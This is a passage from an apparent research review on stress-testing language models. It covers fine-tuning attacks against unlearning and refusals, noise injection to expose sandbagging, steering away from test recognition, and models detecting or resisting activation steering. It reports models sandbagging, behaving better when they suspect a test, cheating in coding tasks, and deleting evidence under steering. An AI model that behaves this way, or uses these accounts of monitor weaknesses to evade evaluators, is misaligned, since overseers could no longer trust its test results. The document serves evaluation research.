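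Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering attacks help an evaluator who already has results from prompt attacks. They used the results of other attacks to predict how well the most successful prompt attack would do on each model, and checked the predictions by leaving out one unlearning method at a time. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 using prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

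Each figure comes from the best set of four attacks. With one of the six prompt attacks held out, there are five ways to choose four from the rest. Adding six tampering attacks raises that to 330, and the best of 330 sets would tend to look better than the best of five even if tampering added little information. But Che and colleagues argue that their experiment may understate the benefit of tampering. The two strongest prompt attacks were so similar that the success of one predicted the success of the other well, and a new kind of attack might be harder to predict from existing prompt attacks. When they predicted the average success of prompt attacks instead of the highest, tampering did not consistently help.

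### A private attack and a different task

The five prompt attacks were already public. To better approximate an unforeseen attack, Che and colleagues used a private one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Only the researchers affiliated with the institute knew how it worked.

Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models, so it would have underestimated the attack on the other five. The correlations were also weaker than before. Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text still clearly correlated with the private attack, but Che and colleagues no longer list activation attacks among the reliable predictors. This weakens the case for using activation attacks to anticipate new prompts, which is what an evaluator of a closed model would want them for.

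The institute also supplied a different test of hazardous biology. Models that scored well on WMDP-Bio tended to score well on this test too, with a correlation of 0.64. After Che and colleagues accounted for that correlation, the tampering results added little information, although pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text were again partial exceptions. They conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks on the same task, but not necessarily about other tasks.

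They then tested refusals instead of forgotten knowledge, using nine versions of Llama 3 8B. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, and one had been trained to comply with anything. Fine-tuning worked better than the best of five prompt attacks on all eight refusing models. The success of tampering did not clearly correlate with the success of prompt attacks, but nine models are too few to rule out a correlation.

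The study also tested the same nine models with Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. Results from the single-turn tampering attacks correlated with Cascade's but generally did not exceed them. This is the study's clearest failure of the engineering analogy, because the supposedly extreme test was milder than an attack that could occur in ordinary use, where people hold conversations with chatbots.

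All these models came from Llama 3 8B, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that others may behave differently.

### A test that every model fails

*TamperBench* covers more models, though it addresses a different question. It reports tests of 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama with added defences. Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model, and the ninth perturbs its embeddings.

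For each model and attack, the software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without reducing the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. This limit excludes attacks that succeed only by severely damaging the model's general abilities. Without it, the most harmful setting for full fine-tuning cut Qwen3 8B's general score from 59% to 18%, so its answers might have been little use to anyone planning harm.

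The benchmark grades answers from 0 to 1 by whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. The most effective type of fine-tuning averaged 0.84 across the models. The embedding attack was comparatively weak on models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which again suggests that activation attacks are a poor way to set an upper limit on what prompts could do.

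Every model fails so badly that the worst-case score barely distinguishes between them. An engineer comparing steel beams would increase the load gradually and note where each one gave way. *TamperBench* includes a small experiment of this kind, with a weaker attack limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples. Booster, a defence adjusted to resist this attack, reduced the harm score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. But every defence in the experiment still left a harm score of at least 0.82 against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning.

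The main experiments in *TamperBench* do not compare tampering with prompt attacks, so they cannot show whether the 64-out-of-65 result would hold for Qwen or Mistral models.

In tests on three open models, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning remained vulnerable to attacks that needed fewer resources and used prompts or altered activations. Training a model specifically to withstand fine-tuning may therefore make fine-tuning less reliable as an upper limit on what prompts can do. Most of the models in the study by Che and colleagues had no such training.

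### Threat or proxy

Most of these doubts about prediction don't matter for an open-weight model. Anyone can download and fine-tune the weights, so a tampering test measures a threat the model will face. Che and colleagues note that Meta reportedly did not include tampering in its safety tests before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3. Tampering is also a realistic threat to a closed model if its weights could be stolen or if the company lets customers fine-tune it, although the company can screen their training data.

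For a closed model that customers can only prompt, tampering is a proxy for what prompts could do, and the two can give very different results. If a company released the weights of the model with representation rerouting, a user could tamper with them to restore its accuracy on hazardous biology to 66%, close to the original 70%. The best of the five published prompt attacks would reach only 28% if the company kept the weights private.

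In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about this study, Casper (2025) argued that a safety case for a closed model could rest on its resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples. Casper reasoned that fine-tuning brings out a harmful ability at least as well as any other known method, so a model that withstands it should also withstand prompts. For open models, Casper proposed a weaker case, that releasing the model would probably be no worse than the alternatives already available.

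The results against Cascade weaken the argument for closed models, at least when attackers can use several turns of conversation. *TamperBench* also raises a practical difficulty, because its results suggest that few if any current models would pass a tampering test. Failing the test does not prove that a prompt could do the same damage. Smart-card evaluators have a similar problem when they attack specially opened samples, and they account for it by scoring how hard the samples are to obtain.

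An evaluator of a closed model could still use results from both prompt attacks and fine-tuning. Doorn and Hansson conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that safety factors and probabilistic risk assessment complement each other. By analogy, prompt attacks could show what known methods achieve, while fine-tuning could provide a safety margin for unknown methods.

With that margin, the company might have to withhold a model that is safe enough behind its chatbot, because taking 66% as the estimate for the rerouted model would mean treating it almost as if it had never unlearned anything. Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how likely someone is to find a prompt that does much better than 28%, and the fine-tuning result does not give that probability.

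## Noise and steering in tests for hidden behaviour

Evaluators can use prompts and fine-tuning to find out what someone could make a model do, but they also need to know whether it behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. A model might deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only because it recognises the test. Its answers alone may not reveal either, so some evaluators disturb the model's internals and check whether its behaviour changes.

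### Noise that raises a test score

Random changes to a model's weights usually lower its score, because they damage calculations that training tuned. A sandbagging model may respond differently, because it withholds answers it could work out. If noise disrupts the withholding before it damages the ability to work out the answers, the score goes up.

Tice and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this idea on ordinary models and on models they had prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag. They added varying amounts of Gaussian noise, random numbers that are mostly close to zero, to the weights and gave the models multiple-choice questions. Noise could raise the sandbagging models' scores, while ordinary models tended to get worse. The researchers concluded that this effect was a reliable sign of sandbagging, whatever the type of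 model. The evaluator needs permission to alter the weights but doesn't need to see their values, so a company could allow the test without handing over its model.

The test's main measure is an improvement ratio:

*highest accuracy at any noise level ÷ accuracy without noise*.

A model that scores 40% without noise and 60% at the best noise level has a ratio of 1.5. But taking the highest of several scores raises the ratio by chance. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, with or without noise. Its best score over ten noise levels would average about 58%, for a ratio of roughly 1.15. An evaluator therefore needs to know what ratio an honest model would get on the same questions.

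*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder trial, run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A "red team" prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one task unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the models had the ability. The other three were benign but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A "blue team" had to identify the sandbaggers. After up to 160 person-hours without training the models, it had classified one of the five correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train them, it classified two correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

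Taylor and colleagues tried noise after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The blue team had not tried it during the game. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well. The difference is probably real (p = 0.018), but the ratios varied too much to help much in judging a single task. If the reported spreads of 0.116 and 0.076 are standard deviations and the ratios follow bell curves, a randomly chosen sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen non-sandbagged one only about 66% of the time.

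Models that the team had only prompted to sandbag typically had a ratio of about 2. The gap may exist because the red team had trained one of its sandbaggers, Cedar, to imitate a weaker model's answers. Cedar may not have been avoiding the right answer through a separate process that noise could disrupt. The method also needs many runs at different noise levels, which takes a lot of compute when each task is long.

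Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration worked better. It restored every sandbagging model to full performance on the demonstrated task, though it sometimes improved benign models too. The demonstration also had to come from the right task. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on a hacking exercise, and training it on other tasks did not restore its performance there.

*Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* (Roger, 2025) reports mixed results with noise. Roger points out that noise usually makes models give false information as well, but argues that false information matters less in some uses, such as training a model not to sandbag. If evaluators can check the answers, they can discard the wrong ones and train the model on the rest.

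### Suppressing the recognition of a test

A different problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave. In one, the model had been sharing its company's techniques with students and could delete the evidence before a compliance scan. The model took no misaligned actions in any scenario, but in more than 80% of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

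Anthropic's researchers then looked for directions associated with tests in the model's activations. They found some with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. They obtained others by subtraction, for example by recording the activations after "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracting those after "The following is a real scenario". They steered the model away from each direction in turn and ran the scenarios again.

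| Test | Mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned, without steering | Misaligned, most effective direction | Claude Sonnet 4, without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In the 100 scenarios, most directions produced misaligned actions in 1–5% of cases or not at all. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random features of the same length, and none produced misaligned actions. This is evidence against the idea that any sufficiently strong disturbance makes the model misbehave.

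The random features are a better control for some directions than for others. The researchers scaled all the autoencoder features to the same length, but the directions obtained by subtraction varied in length. One of the subtraction directions made the model delete the incriminating files in the scenario about students. If that direction was longer than the random features, its effect could be partly due to stronger steering.

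Anthropic also tested an earlier version of the model, saved during training. It mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more under steering, in some cases more than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests probably accounted for some of the improvement during training, but not all of it.

Anthropic reported substantial caveats. It chose the steering strength by trial and error and excluded garbled responses. The model deleted the files without discussing it. Unsteered models usually discuss their misbehaviour, so steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. The directions could also combine recognition of tests with something related to ethics, though Anthropic considered this less likely because the prompts used to obtain them did not mention good or bad behaviour.

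### Later system cards

Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression led to "modest increases" in cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions from operators, with limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic gave two interpretations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in ordinary use than in tests, or suspecting a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case that suspicion would protect it in ordinary use too.

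In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. It said this had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects".

In November 2026 the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reported how often awareness of a test seemed to influence the model. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

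The post criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. Readers cannot tell from the 43% figure whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model that remarks on artificial-looking data and one that decides against stealing a password could both count towards it. Suppressing the awareness and measuring behaviour again, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would at least give an estimate of the effect.

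A simpler experiment changes only the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Anthropic models in a programming environment where they could cheat, with and without an opening line describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings tentative, and the chart of these results covers only one environment.

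Because this experiment uses text, every activation it produces is reachable. It measures something different from suppression because it adds a reason to suspect a test without removing any existing suspicion. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, its cheating rate in ordinary use could be higher than 34%.

### Models that detect an injection

When engineers flip a bit in a throttle controller, only the safety mechanisms they built can respond to it. Language models can sometimes accurately report a disturbance even though no one designed a detector for it.

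Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), added directions representing concepts to models' activations and asked the models whether they detected an "injected thought". In control trials with no injection, Claude models in public use had essentially no false alarms. Some versions with less training in harmlessness and honesty had high false-alarm rates. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, also had high false-alarm rates, and none of the base models showed any net ability to detect injections.

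In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts, such as bread and justice:

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Steering strength | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 to 4 | 40–42% | 42% |
| Chat model | 4 | 38% on average | 0% |
| Chat model | 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| Chat model with its refusal direction removed | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

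The base model reported an injection just as often when there was none, so its 40% is not evidence that it can detect injections. The last two rows are more relevant to evaluators. Training a model to refuse seems to make it deny detecting injections, so a model's failure to report an injection is weak evidence that it could not detect it. Adding a small trained vector to the model also raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without increasing false alarms.

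The researchers compared versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at different stages of training. They found that the ability appeared with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In Gemma, they traced the ability to features in the layers after the injection that respond to disturbances in many directions. These features suppress later ones that otherwise produce the answer "no".

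In other models, detection is less precise or depends heavily on the prompt. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports no false alarms in 30 control trials with a Qwen model and 50 with a Llama model. By the calculation used earlier for car chips, these samples support only the claim that the false-alarm rates are below about 10% and 6%. Both models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly 75.2% of the time in one version of the test. When the prompt included a document arguing that models can introspect, accuracy fell to 37.9%, mainly because the false-alarm rate rose to 97%.

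Random noise can be easier to detect. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) either added noise to a model's activations at one sentence of a text or masked some of those activations, then asked the model which sentence it was. They report that models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion weights, could easily find the sentence, often with perfect accuracy.

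In these experiments, the model is asked about the disturbance directly, which an evaluator testing for sandbagging would not do. When the Gemma researchers asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections, it detected fewer injections and gave more false alarms. None of these studies shows a model detecting an intervention, inferring that it is in a test and therefore changing its behaviour. Still, the separate steps look plausible enough to worry that a model could take steering meant to hide a test as a sign of one.

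### Models that resist steering

A model may also recover while an intervention is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, and it gave a better explanation while the steering was still on.

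Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. In 7,892 responses without steering, no model restarted. An instruction to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate to 14.8%.

A steered model may recover by responding to the off-topic text it has already written, without detecting the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, more often than a steered model given the same kind of text. But after a steered model had corrected itself, it stayed on topic better than the recent text alone would explain. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, so these features account for only part of the recovery.

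If a model recovers from steering during a safety test, the test will underestimate the effect the steering would otherwise have. The bias would be small at a recovery rate of 3.8%, but that rate counts only recoveries stated in the response, and a model might also recover without any such statement. Evaluators could check whether the suppressed representation returns by measuring it throughout the response.

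### Revealing a disposition or creating one

Results are easier to interpret in tests for hidden ability, because random noise cannot teach a model a subject such as chemistry. If a model answers 25% of four-option questions correctly and noise raises this to 70% on a large test, the model almost certainly had the knowledge already. But noise can cause misbehaviour that was not hidden in the model, since a model whose judgement no longer works may delete a file simply because the scenario offers a way to delete it.

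Even a real rise in accuracy does not show why the model was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues found that noise could not distinguish sandbagging from a benign failure to bring out the model's full ability. In *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging*, one of the features that improved a sandbagging model's performance was associated with Japanese emoticons, for no clear reason. If that feature had been labelled something like "deception", researchers could easily have mistaken the improvement for proof of a deceptive motive.

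Comparing a chosen direction with random ones cannot show whether an increase in misbehaviour comes from the concept the direction is labelled with or from something else it represents. Suppose a direction represents both suspicion of a test and concern about harm. Steering away from it would also reduce the model's concern about harm, so the model would misbehave more than it would under random steering, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it behaves well only in tests.

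Evaluators could check this by applying the same steering to ordinary conversations in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If misbehaviour rises from 0% to 8% there too, the loss of suspicion cannot be the explanation. To test the second interpretation of the Opus 4.6 result, they could measure whether the same representations are active when real users attempt misuse. If they are, the unsteered test is probably the better guide to how the model behaves in use. Mowshowitz also thought the question should not be very hard to test.

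Anthropic also ran a check on Sonnet 4.5 without steering. It collected ten responses from the earlier version of the model to each of the 100 scenarios. Among responses that did not mention a test, activity in the test-related features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. This supports the steering result without relying on activations that perhaps no prompt could produce. It also suggests that these features explain only a small part of the model's behaviour.

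A more demanding control uses models whose hidden behaviour is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently in evaluations, so that researchers can check whether steering brings out the planted behaviour. Evaluators also need matching models with nothing planted, to measure how often the method creates misbehaviour itself, because the perturbation searches by Jiang and colleagues often succeeded even on an unaltered Qwen model. But planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that develops during ordinary training, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge about their password-locked models.

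When steering does not change a model's behaviour, the evaluator has to check whether it removed the model's recognition of the test. Mowshowitz reports that steering Opus 4.6 made it mention tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them. Such a model could still behave well because it recognised the test. The financial crimes result for Sonnet 4.5 is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Only 10% of the unsteered responses mentioned a test, so the evaluator cannot tell from a fall in that number whether steering removed any unspoken recognition in the other 90%.

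## Which conventions carry over to activations

An evaluator who steers a model has to confirm that the steering did what it was meant to do. Engineers who inject faults routinely make the same check on their faults, and they have other conventions that AI evaluators could borrow. The table below gives a verdict on eight of them for tests that perturb a language model's activations. "Fails" means the convention would give misleading results, even if the test itself is useful.

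| Convention | What it does in engineering | What it presupposes | Verdict for activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared fault model | Lets others repeat a test and interpret it | The tester can specify the place, the change and the time | Transfers |
| Expected response fixed before the test | Separates a pass from a failure | Someone can specify acceptable behaviour | Transfers |
| Named safety mechanism as the target | Makes clear what a pass is evidence for | The mechanism is separate from what it protects | Transfers with changes: it suits safeguards outside the model |
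| Coverage percentage | Measures how much risk remains | Each fault has a known rate | Fails, except for hardware faults |
| Representative faults | Makes an estimate apply to real use | Engineers have records of real faults | Transfers with changes: testers compare results with those of real prompts |
| Margin beyond expected stress | Allows for what nobody foresaw | Load and strength share a unit | Fails |
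| Rating of attacker capability | Describes whom the product resists | Evaluators can estimate the effort an attack takes | Transfers with changes: the scoring has to be rebuilt |
| Repetition after every change | Keeps the evidence current | Engineers know which parts a change affects | Transfers, but testers have to repeat everything |

### Writing the test down

*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) explains that an engineer has to define a fault's type, location and timing for a system test under ISO 26262. All three have equivalents in a neural network. In *RAPID-DNN* (2026), a study of hardware faults in networks on small devices, the software corrupts each activation independently with a set probability by flipping one of its bits. At a probability of one in a thousand, about four of 4,096 activations would be corrupted. In a steering test, the type is the direction and length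 of the change, the location is a layer and a set of tokens, and the timing is the part of the answer during which steering is on.

A declared fault model makes an activation test repeatable, but it doesn't make results from two models comparable, because a location in a network has no fixed meaning. Layer 13 of one model does not correspond to layer 13 of another, and retraining can move a concept within the same model. Memory addresses also change between versions of a car's software, but engineers can name the variable stored at the address. Nobody has a full list of names for the directions in a language model's activations. Declaring the fault model is still essential, because whether an attack works can depend on the layer. In the Gemma model that Jiang and colleagues altered, a fixed harmful direction worked at layer 13 and at no other layer they tested.

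A fault model can also make an analysis complete. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), engineers who apply the fault model to every element of a system have covered everything at that level of detail. In a chip, for example, they can hold every wire at 0 and then at 1. A tester can work through every layer of a neural network, but not every direction in a layer, because there are infinitely many.

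Fixing the expected response in advance can reveal problems that a success rate hides. The timing monitor that Piper and colleagues tested caught every error, and they found its defect only because they had expected it to report half of the errors under a different label. PAS 8800, an ISO specification for AI in cars, requires pass and fail criteria for every test case of an AI component, according to Hawkins (2025) in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*.

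A tester can set such criteria for a language model even though it has no formal specification. In TR 5469, ISO and the IEC point out that the choice of training data takes the specification's place. Nobody can write down the correct activations at layer 12 after a perturbation, or the one correct answer to a question, but the tester only has to specify the output, and only for narrow cases. For example, an answer must not contain usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The criteria also have to cover garbled answers, which are neither refusals nor harmful.

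In the steering tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers chose the steering strength by trial and error and excluded garbled responses. Testers who explore this way could then fix the strength and the exclusion rule before running the real test on new requests. Otherwise they may unintentionally choose the settings that give the most striking result.

### Which safeguard is under test

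Engineers usually design safeguards that do not interfere with one another, so they can test each one separately. According to TR 5469, this approach does not work in trained models. Developers who add training data to reduce one risk cannot be certain of the data's influence or test it in isolation, and the new data may weaken what the model learned about another risk. Refusal has this problem because the weights that make a model decline a request are the same weights that would write the answer.

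A safeguard outside the model is easier to test. Many chatbots could have a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it, or a monitor that checks the activations for signs of trouble. ISO and the IEC include neuron activations among the signals a monitor can use, although they warn that classifiers often fail silently by giving wrong outputs with high confidence. While the model refuses harmful requests, the filter has almost nothing to catch, just as a plausibility check has almost nothing to catch in a car with no faults. Perturbing the model is a fair test of such a safeguard because the safeguard is meant to handle a misbehaving model.

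Researchers can find a direction in the activations and weaken refusals by removing it, but this locates only part of the refusal mechanism. The version of Llama 2 trained against perturbations at layer 4 still refused about 17% of harmful requests with that direction removed. ISO and the IEC also caution that understanding a network's middle layers is not enough to justify a claim of safety, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation. Removing the direction therefore tests the direction's role more than it tests refusal as a whole.

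### Does a model have a safe state?

A cruise control can reach a safe state by switching itself off. The obvious counterpart for a chatbot is to refuse, which is harmless in most conversations but not when someone urgently needs to know how to treat a poisoning. A more serious problem is that the same disturbed network has to produce the refusal. A model whose only safe state is refusal therefore has the same weakness as the Camry's Task X, which by Barr's account also ran many of the fail-safes.

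In the guidance for AI, the safe state belongs to the system around the model. TR 5469 describes a back-up function built without AI, which can be as simple as cutting the power. In an example by Hawkins, software checks each camera image before a network detects road signs in it, and a rejected image can trigger a safe state in the rest of the vehicle. For a chatbot, a separate program could stop the model, discard the unfinished answer and display a fixed message. This is a reasonable counterpart to a safe state because the program doesn't depend on the model's activations.

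Stopping works less well as a safe state for a model that takes actions. Suppose a model is moving a company's customer records to a new database. If it has redirected incoming payments there but copied only half of the records, stopping it may do more damage than letting it finish. The equivalent of a car's emergency operation might be a program that reverses the model's latest changes. Developers would have to define a safe state for each kind of task, and some tasks may not have one.

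### Coverage without a fault rate

Fault injection can be adapted to study how hardware faults affect neural networks. *TreeFI* (2026) presents a way to estimate how often bit flips in activations or weights make a network fail. The effect of a flip depends on the value it changes, and activations vary with the input, so the method first records how often a layer's values fall within different ranges. It then groups values that a flip would change by similar amounts, injects faults into each group and weights the results by how common the group is. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program*, a trade article, argues that fault injection and diagnostic coverage "do not translate cleanly" to neural networks, which is too pessimistic for hardware faults.

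Suppose that 90% of a layer's activations belong to a group in which 1% of flips cause a failure, and the other 10% belong to a group in which 11% do (both invented). The overall share is

*0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%*.

A tester who injected equally into both groups and forgot the weights would report 6%. Engineers can multiply the 2% by the measured rate of flips in that hardware and then work out how much of the resulting failure rate a safety mechanism removes.

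A perturbation designed to suppress refusals has no rate of occurrence to measure, because no physical process adds that vector to activations a certain number of times per billion hours. Any percentage from a test therefore depends on how the tester picks the perturbations. A tester could report that the altered Gemma withstands random perturbations on 100% of requests, or that it withstands a search for perturbations on 46%, but neither figure would be diagnostic coverage.

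The word "coverage" also has a different meaning in software testing. ISO/IEC (2020), a technical report on testing AI systems, lists neuron coverage and several variants of it. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates. It measures how much of the network the tests have exercised, not how many problems a safeguard catches. A test set could activate every neuron without including any request the model should refuse.

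Perhaps a developer could estimate a rate from ordinary use by recording activations in a sample of conversations and counting how often they come close to a state known to be dangerous, much as the A380's landing gear software counted corrupted values. This would be worth doing, but it would miss rare states. If a million conversations contained none, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million at 95% confidence, or 30 a day for a service with ten million daily conversations. The count would also be a poor guide to attacks, because one person who finds a working prompt and publishes it can raise the rate overnight. It could support a claim about accidents, provided that the developer can justify the threshold for counting an activation as close.

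### Perturbations that resemble real prompts

Without a rate, a tester can still try to make perturbations realistic. For example, the tester could take requests that the model refuses, add a known jailbreak to each, and record how the activations change. The average change could then serve as the perturbation. Unlike random noise, it would have a plausible size and direction.

Developers train their models to withstand the jailbreaks they know about, so the dangerous ones are mostly those they have missed. Perturbations copied from known jailbreaks may therefore resemble problems that developers have already fixed. Natella found the same problem with RTEMS, where the developers' own tests easily caught 72% of the injected faults.

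The correlations that Che and colleagues found between tampering and prompt attacks are a workable substitute for representativeness. One advantage is that testers can see when they fail, as they did for activation attacks when the team tried the UK institute's private attack. Testers would have to repeat the comparison for each family of models and each kind of prompt attack. Where there is no correlation, they can still use perturbations to help find weaknesses, but not to estimate how likely a prompt is to exploit them.

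### A margin needs a unit of stress

To claim that a test goes beyond expected stress, an engineer needs to measure both in the same unit, such as tonnes for a bridge. Testers usually report an activation perturbation as a percentage of the activations' typical length, which at least adjusts for layers with larger activations. But a unit is not much use if the same percentage can correspond to either collapse or no effect, as it did for the altered Gemma.

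Keeping each activation within, say, two standard deviations of its average has the same flaw as clipping in the toy network, because it still allows combinations of values that never occur together.

The best counterpart to a beam's expected load is probably the effect of real text on the activations. A tester could reword a refused request in a thousand ways and measure how far the activations move along a chosen direction. As an invented example, if they move by up to 4 units, and the model begins to comply when someone pushes them by 10, the margin along that direction is 2.5. But the margin may be only 1.1 along another direction, and the tester can't try them all. A steel beam can also fail in several ways, but engineers have a short, well-known list of them to check.

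Even along a single direction, a smaller push can be a harsher test than a larger one. A push of 10 units might produce a fluent harmful answer, while a push of 20 produces nonsense. A tester who tried only 20 would see no harmful answer and wrongly conclude that the model had a comfortable margin. Testers therefore need to try several sizes up to the limit, whereas a beam that has just held 200 tonnes doesn't need to be tested with lighter loads.

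The best evidence against this verdict is that fine-tuning did at least as well as the best published prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. Che and colleagues compared accuracy on the same biology test, which measures the result of an attack rather than its force. This is a sensible way to look for an upper estimate, but it gives no margin in the engineering sense because it doesn't measure how much harder an attacker would have to try. The result is also for fine-tuning, not activation attacks. The verdict would have to change if someone found a kind of perturbation that consistently did more damage than prompts, including prompts spread over a conversation.

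### Rating an attacker who has the weights

ENISA scores attacks on smart cards by the effort they require, and effort also matters for attacks on a model whose weights are public. The scoring would have to change, though, because copies of a model, unlike cards, cost almost nothing, and a failed attempt does not damage them. ENISA's 500-sample threshold would therefore never apply.

Repeating an attack can also take no skill. Once someone has removed a model's refusals and published the result, other people only have to download it. Several such models exist, including the "abliterated" one that Sun and colleagues tested. An open model should therefore get almost no points for the difficulty of repeating an attack, however hard the attack was to devise.

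The rating would be very different for a closed model, because an attacker would first have to steal the weights or take control of the company's servers. Under ENISA's rules for specially opened samples, an activation attack on the closed product would probably count as "not practical".

Even with that rating, the company would have to take activation results seriously if it uses them as a proxy for prompts. It would need to know how hard it is to find a prompt with the same effect, which a rating of the tampering attack does not measure.

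### Starting again after every change

Evidence about the previous version of the A320's flight-control software would not have been enough to clear the new version, whatever made the aircraft pitch down.

When engineers change conventional software, they work out which modules the change affects and verify those again. In an annex to TR 5469, ISO and the IEC apply this practice to AI, together with regression tests and, if the impact is large enough, validation of the complete system. But the annex covers only AI components that meet existing safety standards, a description that hardly fits a large language model. Further training can alter billions of weights at once, and no one can confine the effects to a module, so the tester has to repeat the whole campaign. The tester also has to recalculate the direction used in the perturbation, because the old one may no longer represent the same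 thing.

The system can also change while the weights stay the same. A new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) changes the activations for every request. Storing the weights in fewer bits changes the arithmetic, and a new filter changes what reaches the user.

A developer who repeats the test with the same requests may gradually tune the model to pass them. New requests from the same source would reduce this risk. Developers who release models every few weeks may also object to the cost of repeated testing, but this is a smaller concern because activation attacks require fairly little compute.

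### What the standards ask for

In TR 5469, ISO and the IEC encourage fault injection on AI systems, describing it as an established method that extends directly to them. They note that testers using simulation can inject faults into a whole system, a component or part of a component, and in combinations that real-world tests could not produce. They suggest altering individual weights to imitate faults in the chip. They also say that a fault model for machine learning should take into account the data sets, the model, the learning process and the link between machine learning and the safety life cycle. These clauses give no method for choosing a perturbation to activations, no limit on its size and no rule for passing the test.

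The TS 22440 series is due to replace TR 5469. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope is unchanged and includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked applications, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

For cars, the main document is ISO's PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It has a clause on fault models and an annex on where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning. ISO explains in the introduction that uses of AI are too varied, and the field changes too quickly, for detailed requirements, so the document concentrates on how to build an assurance argument for each project. ISO also states in the summary that the document does not focus on the details of particular methods such as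 deep neural networks. A team that wanted to perturb activations would have to design the test itself.

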